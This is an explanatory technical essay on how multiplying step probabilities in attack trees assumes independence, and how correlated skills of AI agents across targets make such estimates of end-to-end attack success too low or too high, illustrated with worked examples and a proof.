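# Correlated Sub-Capabilities and the Independence Assumption in Attack-Tree Product Rules

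## What does multiplying step probabilities in an attack tree assume?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The attacker's goal is at the top and is called the root. Each level below splits a goal into smaller ones, down to steps that need no further splitting, which are called leaves. The term comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose *Attack Trees* (1999) includes a tree for opening a physical safe. A burglar can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or tamper with its installation beforehand. The root is an OR node because achieving any one of these goals is enough. Further down the tree, overhearing the combination is an AND node because the burglar must achieve every goal beneath it, which means both listening in on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it. Engineers already had a similar diagram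 for accidents, the fault tree, which *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, dates to 1961.

The analyst assigns a value to every leaf and works upward to calculate the values of the other nodes. In Schneier's main example, the values are monetary costs. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs as much as all its children combined. He mentions the probability of success as another possible value but gives no rule for combining probabilities.

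Mauw and Oostdijk formalize the method in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They define an attack as a collection of leaves that together reach the root, and the meaning of a tree as the set of all such attacks. They also derive algebraic conditions under which calculating upward from the leaves gives the same answer as listing and valuing every attack. Their definition deliberately leaves out causal relations between steps, including their order in time, so the tree records which combinations of steps suffice but not whether success at one step makes success at another more likely.

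### The product rules and a small example

For probabilities, the usual procedure is to multiply success probabilities at an AND node and failure probabilities at an OR node:

P(AND node) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR node) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Take an attacker who wants data from a machine inside an organisation's network. The root is (A1 OR A2) AND B AND C, with these leaves:

| Leaf | Type of step | Success probability |
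|---|---|---|
| A1 | Exploiting a public-facing service | 0.5 |
| A2 | Logging in with a leaked password | 0.3 |
| B | Exploiting an internal machine | 0.5 |
| C | Extracting data with a little-documented tool | 0.6 |

The probability that both ways in fail is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the attacker gets in with probability 0.65. Multiplying the probabilities under the AND node gives 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.195, which is the end-to-end probability, or the probability that the attacker reaches the root.

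Each number in the table is a marginal probability, the average success rate of one step across the targets, runs and attacker settings the analyst has in mind (the reference population), regardless of what happens at the other steps. Schneier insisted that an analyst has to combine the tree with knowledge about the attackers, who differ in skill, access and money. According to the 2013 survey, Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees to security in 2003, thought useful leaf probabilities were too difficult to assign and recommended a different kind of risk analysis.

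The 0.65 also assumes that the attacker will try the second way in if the first one fails. The same survey describes 2005 work by Yager that treats this case separately from an attacker who just picks the action with the best odds. The latter attacker would use A1 alone and succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) also distinguishes the probability of the most likely attack from the total probability of success. Both figures come from multiplying along the AND node, so both depend on the assumption behind that multiplication.

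### Independence

Two steps are independent if knowing the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. Out of 1,000 attacks on the example network, 650 get past the entry stage. If B is independent of entry, it succeeds in half of those 650 attacks and would also succeed in half of the 350 where entry failed. Both steps therefore succeed in 325 attacks. If C succeeds in 60 per cent of these, as it does overall, 195 attacks reach the root.

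An attacker stuck outside the network never tries B, so the marginal probability of B is how often B would succeed if the attacker got a chance at the internal machine in all 1,000 cases. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) points out that Schneier's own trees contain hidden prerequisites of this sort. In one of them, the attacker has to get access to a hard drive before reading a file on it, although the tree shows the two steps side by side.

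For three or more steps, the product rule generally requires mutual independence, meaning that the outcomes of any group of steps leave the probabilities of the others unchanged. Independence between every pair of steps is not enough. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. One step succeeds if the first coin lands heads, another if the second coin does, and a third if the coins match. Any two of these steps are independent, and each succeeds half the time, so the product rule gives 1/8 for all three succeeding. The true probability is 1/4, because the third step always succeeds when both coins land heads.

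Working upward hides this requirement, because each node passes a single number to its parent. Schneier counted that as an advantage, since an analyst can fit someone else's finished tree into a larger one knowing only the value at its root. With probabilities, that value is enough only if the branches are independent. According to *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023), they are independent if all the leaves are independent and the branches share no nodes. Otherwise, an analyst can see from the 0.65 at the entry node how often entry succeeds, but not whether the attacks that get in are also the ones that would succeed at B.

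### Marginal and conditional probabilities

For two steps the missing piece has an exact form. The joint probability, which is the probability that both succeed in the same attack, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

Cov is the covariance of the two outcomes, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the steps tend to succeed together, negative when one tends to succeed where the other fails, and, because the outcomes are binary, zero exactly when the steps are independent. The same term enters an OR node with the opposite sign, since P(A1 or A2) = P(A1) + P(A2) − P(A1 and A2).

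The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show how much the covariance can matter. An agent performs two steps that depend on the same fair toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a success probability of 1/2, and the joint probability is also 1/2. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the joint probability is 0. If each step has its own coin, the joint probability is 1/4, which is what the product rule gives in all three cases. The covariances are 1/4, −1/4 and 0, respectively. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would record 1/2 for each step in every case, and more tests of this kind would not help tell the cases apart.

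Lin and colleagues write the identity with a correlation coefficient ρ, which rescales the covariance to lie between −1 and 1:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √(P(A)(1 − P(A))) × √(P(B)(1 − P(B)))

For the coin steps, the right-hand side is 1/4 + ρ/4. They are interested in agents that state a confidence at each step. The coin agent could report 50 per cent every time and be perfectly calibrated, meaning it is right as often as its stated confidence implies, yet the product of its two confidences could still be too high or too low as an estimate of its chance of completing the whole task.

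There is a second exact formula, the chain rule, and it contains no correction term:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For the running example, with A standing for entry by either route, the chain rule gives P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). This holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, as long as the events after "given" have some chance of happening. An analyst can therefore always multiply correct conditional probabilities, in which each step's success rate refers only to the attacks that got through all the earlier steps. Replacing them with marginal probabilities requires independence, or at least that the two kinds of probability be equal at every step. The calculation of 0.195 makes that replacement for B and C, and its 0.65 factor also assumes that the two entry routes are independent.

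*A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, 2014) includes an example based on an attack–defence tree, which adds the defender's countermeasures to the attacker's steps. In the example, an anti-virus program protects a computer only if the owner has installed it AND it is running. The owner has installed it with probability 0.6. If installed, it runs with probability 0.9, and if not, it cannot run. The chain rule gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for working protection. The marginal probability that the program runs is also 0.54, because it runs only where someone has installed it. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.324, which is too low by 0.216, the covariance between the program being installed and running.

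Two analysts could therefore write 0.9 and 0.54 beside the same leaf, "run anti-virus", and both be correct, but for different sets of cases. Only the first could safely multiply that value by the probabilities of the other steps. Each leaf value needs a note of which cases it covers, because the tree diagram doesn't show which kind of probability the analyst meant.

Kordy and colleagues explain that the usual procedure calculates a node's value from the values of its children, regardless of what the children mean, and so implicitly treats all actions as independent. They call this a very strong assumption, "unrealistic for real-life situations", and instead attach a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities, to the tree. They support their criticism with examples, choosing the probabilities by intuition and leaving the estimation of real ones to other research. The examples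 show that dependence occurs in quite ordinary scenarios, but not how strong it is for any actual attacker or how large an error results.

Wideł and colleagues also criticize the assumption that all nodes are independent. They name it as one of two main drawbacks of the standard procedure, the other being that it handles only one quantity at a time.

Multiplying step probabilities along a run, even conditional ones, assumes that the run succeeds if and only if every step does. Lin and colleagues note that this assumption fails for AI agents that retry a failed action or change their plan, since the run can still succeed after a step fails. In an attack tree, the natural fix is to count a leaf as a success if the agent completes the step at any point in the run, regardless of the number of attempts. The leaf probabilities then have to come from tests that allow the same retries.

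### Repeated leaves and correlated leaves

The upward calculation can also go wrong when the same leaf appears in more than one place, a separate problem that is easy to mistake for dependence. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the tree (a OR b) AND (b OR c), with costs of 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. Working upward, the analyst picks the lower-cost child on each side, which is b both times, and adds the two costs to get 4. But the attacker has to perform b only once, so the minimum cost is 2.

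The same double counting occurs with probabilities. The running example can be rewritten as (A1 AND B AND C) OR (A2 AND B AND C), which describes the same attacks in Mauw and Oostdijk's semantics. The product rules give 0.15 for the first branch and 0.09 for the second, so the root becomes 1 − 0.85 × 0.91 = 0.2265 instead of 0.195. The calculation treats the two occurrences of B as independent events, when they are the same event.

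The remedy is to evaluate the formula as a whole. B fails with probability 0.5, which ends the attack. If B succeeds, the attack still needs (A1 OR A2) AND C, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39. The overall probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.39, which is again 0.195. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues automate this kind of splitting with a binary decision diagram, a structure that branches on each leaf at most once along any path. Fault-tree analysts had already used these diagrams to compute failure probabilities. Computation can be slow because the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also prove that even finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard once branches share nodes, so a method that is fast on every such tree is unlikely to exist. They report that the diagrams are often small in practice. Wideł and colleagues describe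 another method, by Kordy and Wideł, whose running time is exponential only in the number of repeated leaves.

None of this accounts for correlation between different leaves. Every leaf appears once in the original form of the running example, so there is no double counting to repair. The step-by-step evaluation above still multiplied 0.5 by 0.65 by 0.6, and it would give 0.195 whether B and C were unrelated or almost always succeeded together. Its logic is correct, but it uses only marginal probabilities, which do not include the covariance between B and C.

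Leaf labels can make the two problems hard to tell apart. Kordy and Wideł treat two nodes with the same label as one action. But if the attacker has to exploit two different internal machines, those are two events even if the analyst gave them the same label, so merging them would be wrong. They are separate leaves whose outcomes may well be correlated.

An analyst can sometimes represent a correlation as a repeated leaf. If steps B and C both require the same administrator's password, the analyst can add getting that password as a leaf under both steps. Evaluating the whole formula then accounts for that part of the dependence. This works because the attacker either has the password or does not. An ability that helps with both B and C is harder to represent as a leaf, because an attacker can have more or less of it, and having more raises the chance of success at both steps without guaranteeing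 either.

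## Why would one AI agent succeed or fail at several steps together?

A language model's weights do not change between attacks, so its level of skill seems to be fixed, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable. On this view, a skill that steps B and C share makes both easier or both harder, but their marginal probabilities already reflect that, so the shared skill adds no correlation between them.

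The objection holds if the same agent repeatedly attacks the same target from the same starting conditions. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note that a fixed agent has a fixed success probability on a fixed task, and that repeated attempts randomize only the outcome. But an evaluator who assigns 0.5 to a leaf usually means an average over many targets. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent faces one task three-quarters of the time and succeeds with probability 0.2, and faces another the rest of the time and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its average success probability is 0.35.

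If the agent tries the same randomly chosen task twice, both attempts succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19, whereas the product rule gives 0.35² = 0.1225. The gap of 0.0675 equals the variance of the success probability across tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu derive for the general case. The agent's skill is the same on both attempts, but a first success is evidence that the task was the easy one, where a second success is more likely.

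Software engineers met the same puzzle decades earlier. A program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input, so its failures look deterministic. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that they are nevertheless random in use, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) applied this reasoning to programs that separate teams write so that one can cover for another. If θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, two such programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², as independence requires. Over a randomly chosen input X, however,

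P(both fail) = (average of θ(X))² + Var(θ(X))

Unless every input is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, and the results clearly ruled out independent failures.

An attack tree has two different steps instead of two programs doing the same job, so a covariance takes the place of the variance. Let p_A(x) and p_B(x) be the agent's success probabilities at steps A and B against target x. If the outcomes are independent for each target, then over a random target X,

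Cov(A, B) = Cov(p_A(X), p_B(X))

This covariance is positive only if targets that are easy at A also tend to be easy at B. Differences in difficulty between targets don't guarantee this, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

### The reference population

The correlation between two steps therefore depends on the population of targets as well as on the agent. Littlewood and colleagues likewise say that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment and can vary considerably from one user to another.

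An evaluator who cares about only one organisation can calculate the probabilities for that organisation alone. Differences between targets then no longer affect the calculation, but the leaf values must also be specific to that organisation. If the agent succeeds at B in 90 per cent of runs against it, the leaf value for B should be 0.9, even if the population average is 0.5. An evaluator who keeps the 0.5 can't justify the product rule on the ground that the target is fixed.

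The correlation measured between an agent's successes at different steps depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish an agent's average on the benchmark's own tasks from its average on the wider set of tasks that the benchmark is supposed to represent. An evaluator can estimate the first precisely by running more attempts, but even perfect knowledge of it leaves the second uncertain, because extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Correlations have the same limitation. If a benchmark contains only popular, well-documented software, the agent may do uniformly well on it, and the covariance between two steps will be close to zero. Adding obscure systems could lower the average success rate on both steps and raise their covariance without any change to the agent.

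### Sources of positive dependence

Some targets match what the agent learned in training better than others. One organisation may run widely used software with plenty of public documentation, while another runs a product with a few hundred customers. Organisations often buy their public-facing services and internal machines from the same suppliers and update them on the same schedule, so an agent that succeeds at A1 is more likely to succeed at B too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which estimates the difficulty of agent tasks from past results, notes that such estimates may also reflect how familiar a task is.

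Agents usually choose their words and actions partly at random, so one run against a target may start with a good plan and another with a poor one. The agent then works from that plan at every later step. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, may also differ between attackers in the reference population. A scaffold that cuts off long outputs hinders the agent throughout the attack. For this reason, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes an agent by its model and scaffold together.

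**Carry-over.** The first step can change the agent's chances at the second. The agent may leave entry with useful notes about the network, with more access than B requires, or with a wrong belief, for instance about which version of a program is running. Lin and colleagues list an early parsing error that spreads to later steps as one source of uncertainty specific to agents. Carry-over differs from shared causes such as familiar software or a good plan, which can help at both steps without either step affecting the other. Because of carry-over, some dependence would remain even if the evaluator held the target, the scaffold and the agent's skill constant.

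**The evaluator's uncertainty.** Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that A1 and B each succeed with probability 0.4 or that each succeeds with probability 0.6. The best single estimate for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the two estimates gives 0.25. But if the steps are otherwise independent, both succeed with probability 0.16 or 0.36, which averages 0.26. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and aleatory if not. They warn that epistemic uncertainty may introduce dependence among events, which analysts can miss if they don't model the uncertainty correctly. In nuclear safety this is called the "state-of-knowledge correlation", which arises when analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data.

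Differences between targets, differences between runs and carry-over all affect the agent's outcomes, so they would appear as correlations between steps in a sufficiently long log of attacks. The evaluator's uncertainty would not, because the steps are independent whether the true probability is 0.4 or 0.6. The evaluator could use a long log to find out which figure is right.

However, this uncertainty links results across targets. Suppose an agent attacks 100 independently chosen targets, and B succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the population and 0.1 on the other half. The expected number of successes is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, exactly as if every target had a probability of 0.5, because drawing an easy target doesn't change the odds for the next draw. An evaluator who is unsure whether B's probability is 0.4 or 0.6 at every target also expects 50 successes on average,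 but the actual number will probably be near 40 or near 60, and the standard deviation of the forecast is about 11. Attacking more targets does not average out this error, because a wrong estimate of the agent's skill is wrong at every target.

Evaluators can easily underestimate their uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. Treating all 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 0.073, almost three times as much.

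Whether an uncertainty is about outcomes or knowledge can depend on the question. Across many organisations, the match between software and agent varies. For one particular organisation the match is fixed, and an evaluator who may not know what software the organisation runs could look it up. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition allows for this because it depends on what the modeller could still find out.

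### Item response theory

Students who answer one algebra question correctly tend to get the next one right as well, although the first answer does not cause the second. Item response theory, a branch of test statistics, explains this pattern with an unobserved skill θ for each student and a difficulty b for each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, and with attack steps in place of questions, the formula is

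P(success at step j | θ) = σ(θ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of success is 0.5 when skill equals difficulty, about 0.9 when skill is 2.2 higher, and about 0.1 when skill is 2.2 lower. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every skill and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses a version with an additional parameter, notes that the scale has no meaning of its own and anchors it to the time people need to complete each task.

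The theory also assumes that outcomes are independent once the skill is fixed:

P(A1 and B | θ) = σ(θ − b_A1) × σ(θ − b_B)

This is conditional independence. The product rule is correct at each level of skill but fails for the average over different levels. Both factors rise with θ, so they are high together, and the average of their product exceeds the product of their averages. Eckhardt and Lee's argument has the same structure, with the input in place of skill.

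Researchers already fit such models to AI agents. *CWE-bench* (2026) applies the Rasch model to 250 security tasks, with four attempts per agent at each task. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77 per cent for the top group of agents, 61 per cent for the middle group and 42 per cent for the bottom group. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the fitted model scores 0.937 at separating successes from failures, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

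These fits compare many agents and give each of them one skill value, θ, for all tasks. That explains why strong agents succeed on many of the same tasks, but θ is constant for any single agent, so the model predicts that the agent's outcomes on any two tasks are independent. To describe correlation within one agent, θ must instead mean the agent's effective skill against a particular target in a particular run. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly does this by counting the same AI model under a different prompt or scaffold as a separate test-taker. A good fit across agents does not establish that one agent's effective skill varies from target to target, or by how much.

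In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) infer a system's skills from its own results, without comparing it to other systems, by using tasks whose demands researchers have described in advance. They object that ordinary item response theory measures each system relative to the others, so its skill estimate may change when someone adds a new system. For attacks, the task descriptions might include the age and popularity of the target's software.

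### One skill or two

A single θ may be too simple for the running example. A1 and B call for exploitation, whereas C uses a little-documented tool and calls for recall of obscure tooling. Call these skills θ_E and θ_R. A step that draws on both could have either of these success probabilities:

Compensatory: P = σ(θ_E + θ_R − d)

Noncompensatory: P = σ(θ_E − b_E) × σ(θ_R − b_R)

Here d is the overall difficulty of the step, and b_E and b_R are its difficulties for the two skills. In the compensatory version, a surplus of one skill makes up for a shortage of the other. For example, an agent that doesn't remember how a tool works might be good enough at experimenting to find out. In the noncompensatory version, a serious shortage of either skill makes failure likely.

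Huang and colleagues compared the two versions on 1,040 planning problems, using models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding a second skill in the compensatory form barely improved predictions of held-out answers, reducing the average error measure from 0.357 to 0.353. The noncompensatory form reduced it to 0.325. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the skill of working out whether an action is possible and what it will change, but had little effect on the skill of working out which situations are reachable. Because the study used puzzles and fairly small models, we can't infer much from the result about how many skills an attack requires, but it does show that two abilities can develop separately even when both sound like "planning".

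In the running example, we can let A1 and B depend only on θ_E, and C only on θ_R. C is then independent of A1 and B if the two skills vary independently across targets and runs, but otherwise it may not be. Burden and colleagues estimated separate navigation and vision skills for 68 entrants in a competition in a simulated 3D arena. The two skills were correlated across entrants, though some in the middle of the field were noticeably better at one than the other. θ_E and θ_R could similarly be correlated across targets if organisations with unusual software also tend to require unusual tools.

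### The two kinds of target in the running example

To keep the arithmetic short, let exploitation skill take only two values. A1 and B each succeed with probability 0.9 on the half of targets whose software is familiar to the agent, and with probability 0.1 on the unfamiliar half. In the Rasch model, this corresponds to a difficulty of 0 for both steps and a θ_E of about 2.2 or −2.2. The success probabilities of the password login and the data extraction don't depend on the kind of target.

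| Leaf | Familiar target | Unfamiliar target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Within each kind of target, all four leaves are independent. Their averages across the two kinds match the original leaf values, so the product rule still gives 0.195 for the root. But out of 1,000 attacks, A1 and B both succeed in 405 of the 500 on familiar targets and 5 of the 500 on unfamiliar ones, for a total of 410, compared with 250 under the product rule.

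The numbers are invented, and the gap between the two kinds is deliberately wide. *CWE-bench* includes some tasks that every agent always solved and others that none ever solved, so large differences in difficulty occur. But its tasks are separate, so they cannot be used to tell whether a target that is hard at one step of an attack is also hard at the next.

### Negative dependence

Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. Agents often work under a limit on time or tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Suppose that half of the runs use most of their time or tokens on entry, so that A1 succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, while the other half save most for later and have these probabilities reversed. Each step still succeeds half the time, but both succeed with probability 0.21 instead of 0.25.

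A shared budget can instead add to the positive dependence. On a familiar target, the agent may get in quickly and have plenty of time left for B, while on an unfamiliar one it may use up nearly all its time on the first step. The direction of the effect depends on whether runs differ mainly in how they divide their effort or in how much effort the target demands.

Defenders can also make the chance of success at B depend on what happened at A1. If a successful but noisy entry triggers an alarm, the agent reaches the internal machine just as someone starts looking for it, and B becomes harder. But if failed attempts make most of the noise, a clean entry suggests that nobody has noticed the agent, and B is more likely to succeed after a success at A1 than after a failure.

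Lin and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which a step achieves its own goal but makes the next one certain to fail. An evaluator could count such a step as a failure by defining a step's success as leaving the attack winnable. An attack would then reach its goal exactly when every step succeeded, even if the agent had made mistakes and recovered from them. But nobody can observe this kind of success during the attack, because it depends on whether any way to win remains.

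Positive and negative dependence can occur in the same population. In the running example, suppose budgets or alarms make A1 and B as negatively dependent as possible within each kind of target, without changing their success rates there. On familiar targets, each step fails in only 10 per cent of attacks, so both must still succeed together in at least 80 per cent. On unfamiliar targets, they might never succeed together. The average joint success rate is then 0.40, still well above the product rule's 0.25, because the two kinds of target differ so much.

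## Which way does ignoring the correlation bias the estimate, and by how much?

In the running example, A1 and B both succeed in 410 of 1,000 attacks, whereas the product rule gives 250. The size of this gap depends on the success probabilities. But if the steps all depend on one shared skill, and more of that skill never makes any step harder, the product rule never overestimates the chance that they all succeed.

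### Proof for a shared skill

Let p_A(θ) and p_B(θ) be the success probabilities of two steps at skill θ. Neither falls as θ rises, and the outcomes are independent once θ is fixed. Draw two skill values, θ and θ′, independently from the reference population. The higher value gives a success probability at least as high at both steps, so the two differences below cannot have opposite signs:

(p_A(θ) − p_A(θ′)) × (p_B(θ) − p_B(θ′)) ≥ 0

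Now multiply out the brackets and take the average, written E. The two terms that use the same skill value for both steps each average E[p_A × p_B]. The two that mix θ with θ′ each average E[p_A] × E[p_B], because the draws are independent. Therefore

2 × E[p_A × p_B] − 2 × E[p_A] × E[p_B] ≥ 0

and the average of the product is at least the product of the averages. They are equal only if one of the steps has the same success probability at essentially every skill level in the population.

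The argument extends to a third step because p_A × p_B also never falls as θ rises, so it can replace p_A while p_C replaces p_B. Repeating this substitution covers any number of steps. The product rule therefore either underestimates the probability of an AND node or gets it right.

The same argument applies to the failure probabilities at an OR node. These all fall as θ rises, so the two differences again cannot have opposite signs. The probability that every step fails is therefore at least the product of the individual failure probabilities, so the product rule overestimates the probability of success at an OR node. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use the related fact that replacing one of two events with its opposite reverses the sign of their correlation, while replacing both leaves the correlation unchanged. Two steps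 that tend to succeed together therefore tend to fail together, with the same correlation.

The result also holds for two skills, such as exploitation (θ_E) and recall of obscure tools (θ_R), if they vary independently and no step gets harder as either rises. At any fixed θ_R, the inequality holds for the averages over θ_E. Those averages never fall as θ_R rises, so the same argument applies again. The result can fail if the skills trade off, for example if the targets that suit the agent's exploitation skill tend to be the ones with tools it cannot recall. A step that needs θ_E and one that needs θ_R can then be negatively dependent.

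### The running example recalculated

On a familiar target, both ways in fail with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the attacker gets in with probability 0.93. On an unfamiliar one, they both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the attacker gets in with probability 0.37. Multiplying by the matching probabilities for B and then C gives the rest of this table:

| Stage reached | Familiar target | Unfamiliar target | Average | Product rule |
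|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Entry and B | 0.837 | 0.037 | 0.437 | 0.325 |
| Entry, B and C | 0.502 | 0.022 | 0.262 | 0.195 |

The end-to-end probability is 0.262, about a third higher than the product rule's 0.195. The entry figure was already correct because the password login works equally often on both kinds of target. The error comes from the figure for B. Out of 1,000 attacks, 650 get in, and 465 of those are on familiar targets, where B usually works. B therefore succeeds in 67 per cent of the attacks that reach it, rather than the 50 per cent the product rule assumes.

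The password login makes the error smaller, since it lets in some attackers regardless of their exploitation skill. Without it, the end-to-end probability would be 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.246, which is 64 per cent higher than the product rule's 0.15. Dependence at C would make the error larger. If C succeeded with probability 0.9 on familiar targets and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, its average would still be 0.6, but the end-to-end probability would rise to 0.382, almost twice the product rule's value.

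Suppose instead that only the password login changes, working with probability 0.5 on familiar targets and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones, so that its average is still 0.3. Entry now succeeds with probability 0.57, so the product rule's 0.65 is too high, as the proof requires for an OR node. The end-to-end probability remains 0.262. The attacker gets in less often on unfamiliar targets, but those attacks would usually have failed at B anyway, and with these numbers the small gain on familiar targets exactly offsets the loss. The product rule therefore overestimates the probability of entry and underestimates that of the whole attack.

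### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try the same step several times needs only one success, so the attempts form an OR node. With three attempts at B, the agent's probability of success is 0.999 on familiar targets and 0.271 on unfamiliar ones, for an average of 0.635. Treating the attempts as independent gives 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Ten attempts raise the average to 0.826, whereas the independent calculation gives 0.999. An evaluator assuming independence would expect seven attempts to give a 99 per cent chance of success, but the agent needs 38.

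These figures assume that attempts on the same target are independent. An agent that learned from its failures could do better, and one that repeated the same mistake would do worse.

The error looks much larger from the defender's side. Ignoring the correlation gives a probability of 0.001 that the internal machine withstands ten attempts, but the correct value is 0.174 because half of the targets are ones on which the agent rarely succeeds.

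The same overestimate can arise with different attacks on one computer. Xu, Da and Xu (2016), in *Cyber Epidemic Models with Dependences*, model a network in which a computer becomes infected if an attack by any infected neighbour succeeds or if its user visits a malicious website. They argue that attacks are positively dependent when malware coordinates them. For given individual success rates, the successes then tend to coincide, which lowers the chance that at least one attack works. They note that the individual rates are fairly easy to measure, for example with a single infected neighbour, but such an experiment gives no information about the dependence. They say essentially all earlier models of this kind had assumed independence, which can make the results "unnecessarily restrictive or even incorrect".

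### Trees with both kinds of node

Most attack trees contain both AND and OR nodes, whose errors have opposite signs. Take four leaves, W, X, Y and Z, that each succeed with probability 0.9 on familiar targets and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the attacker has to pass two stages and has two ways through each:

(W OR X) AND (Y OR Z)

On a familiar target, each of the two stages succeeds with probability 0.99, so both succeed with probability 0.980. On an unfamiliar target, these probabilities are 0.19 and 0.036. The average probability that both succeed is 0.508, while the product rule gives 0.75² = 0.563. The rule overestimates this attack's probability of success even though the root is an AND node.

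Swapping the two kinds of node gives (W AND X) OR (Y AND Z), where the attacker has two routes of two steps each. The attack succeeds with probability 0.964 on familiar targets and 0.020 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.492 on average. The product rule gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.438, so it underestimates the probability of this attack, which has an OR node at the root.

Correcting only some of the nodes can make the estimate worse. In the first tree, the true success rate of each stage is (0.99 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.59. An analyst who used this correct rate for both stages but still multiplied them would get 0.348, which is 0.160 below the true value. The uncorrected estimate of 0.563 was only 0.055 too high, because the underestimate at the AND node offset part of the overestimate at the OR nodes.

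Suppose all the leaves have the same success probability p on any given target, but p varies between targets. Let h(p) be the tree's success probability at that value. The product rule evaluates h at the average p, whereas the correct answer is the average of h(p) over the targets. The product rule's estimate is therefore too low if the curve of h bends upward and too high if it bends downward. For k ≥ 2 leaves, an AND node has h(p) = pᵏ, which bends upward everywhere, and an OR node has h(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which bends downward everywhere.

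For (W OR X) AND (Y OR Z), h(p) = (2p − p²)², which curves upward below about p = 0.42 and downward above it. If the leaves succeed with probability 0.3 on familiar targets and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones, the true average is 0.148 but the product rule gives 0.130, an underestimate for the same tree that it overestimated before. The direction of the error therefore depends on both the tree's structure and the leaf probabilities.

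The bias can also change direction when several programs vote on an answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that the probability of a wrong majority is a convex function of each program's failure probability below 0.5 and a concave one above it. If, on every input, fewer than half of all possible programs fail, assuming independence makes voting look more reliable than it is. But there may be a few inputs on which 60 per cent of programs fail. Adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs, so a large vote can be less reliable than a single program even if the average program fails very rarely.

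### Longer attacks

For a chain of steps that must all succeed, the product rule's relative error grows quickly with the number of steps. In the table below, every step has an average success probability of 0.5. The third column uses the two kinds of target, where every step succeeds with probability 0.9 on one kind and 0.1 on the other. In the fourth column, all steps on a given target share one success probability, which varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across targets.

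| Steps | Product rule | Two kinds of target | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.365 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.295 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.091 |

In the uniform case, the probability that k steps all succeed is the average of pᵏ over values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). The product rule gives 2⁻ᵏ. They differ because each success is evidence that the target is easy. Half of the attacks pass the first step, but two-thirds of those also pass the second, three-quarters of those that pass both also pass the third, and so on. The product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × k/(k + 1) equals 1/(k + 1).

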